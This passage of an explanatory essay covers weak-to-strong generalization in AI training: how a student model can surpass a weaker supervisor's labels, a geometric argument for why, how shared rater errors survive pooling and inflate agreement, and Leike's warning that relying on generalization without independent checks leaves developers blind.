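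The researchers could see the improvement only because they had correct labels. In the example with 60% and 75% accuracy, the student must disagree with its supervisor on at least 15% of the questions. A supervisor grading by its own answers would mark every disagreement as a mistake, and would give full marks to a student that had copied all its answers, errors included. An improvement of kind C can therefore look like a decline to the supervisor.

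### What later theory added

A simple geometric argument explains how a student can outperform its teacher. Imagine every possible set of answers as a point, and the answers the student is able to give as a region with no dents or holes. Training on the teacher's labels moves the student to the point in that region nearest the teacher. If the correct answers also lie in the region, the distances satisfy

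(teacher to truth)² ≥ (student to truth)² + (student to teacher)²

The student is therefore closer to the truth than the teacher, by at least the square of their disagreement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends earlier work of this kind to measures that compare probability distributions, again under certain assumptions. In its analysis of classification tasks, the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. Training the strong model for too long makes it fit the mistakes in the weak labels.

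The gain disappears if the student can reproduce all of the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. The teacher's point then lies inside the region, and a fully trained student ends up there. This is why a future model's knowledge of human mistakes matters.

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the improvement to the student correcting some wrong labels and applying what it has learned to kinds of input that the labels cover poorly.

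### Random errors and shared errors

Pooling many raters' choices cancels their random errors but keeps the errors they share, and raters who share errors can agree more often than raters who don't. Suppose the raters in two groups each choose the better of two answers 70% of the time. In the first group, each rater makes mistakes at random. In the second, every rater makes the same mistake on the same 30% of pairs. Two raters from the first group would agree on 58% of pairs, and two from the second would agree on all of them. The second group would look better, although only the first group's choices could teach a reward model to pick the better answer nearly every time. Coyne notes that developers use agreement between raters to validate their judgements, because they take it as a sign of a real standard.

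Coyne also says that Condorcet-style reasoning can justify taking the majority's verdict on a factual question, but only if raters are right more often than not. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is right about 21% of the time, which makes it less accurate than a single rater.

Burns and colleagues' student models did more than average out random errors. Their supervisors' mistakes depended on the content of each example, which makes them much harder to remove than random noise. The students still corrected these mistakes without being told where they were, so they may correct some errors and copy others. Finding out which requires a check that doesn't rely on the supervisor.

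Leike had warned against this kind of reliance on generalization in 2022, a year before he co-wrote the paper with Burns. He wrote that developers who depend on it without evaluating the results are "flying blind" because they can't tell when it stops working. He accepts it as a way to reduce the human work of evaluation, for example when a reward model scores many outputs and people judge a random sample of the same kind of output. Checking the sample shows when the reward model departs from the raters' judgement, but it would not catch an error that all the raters share.
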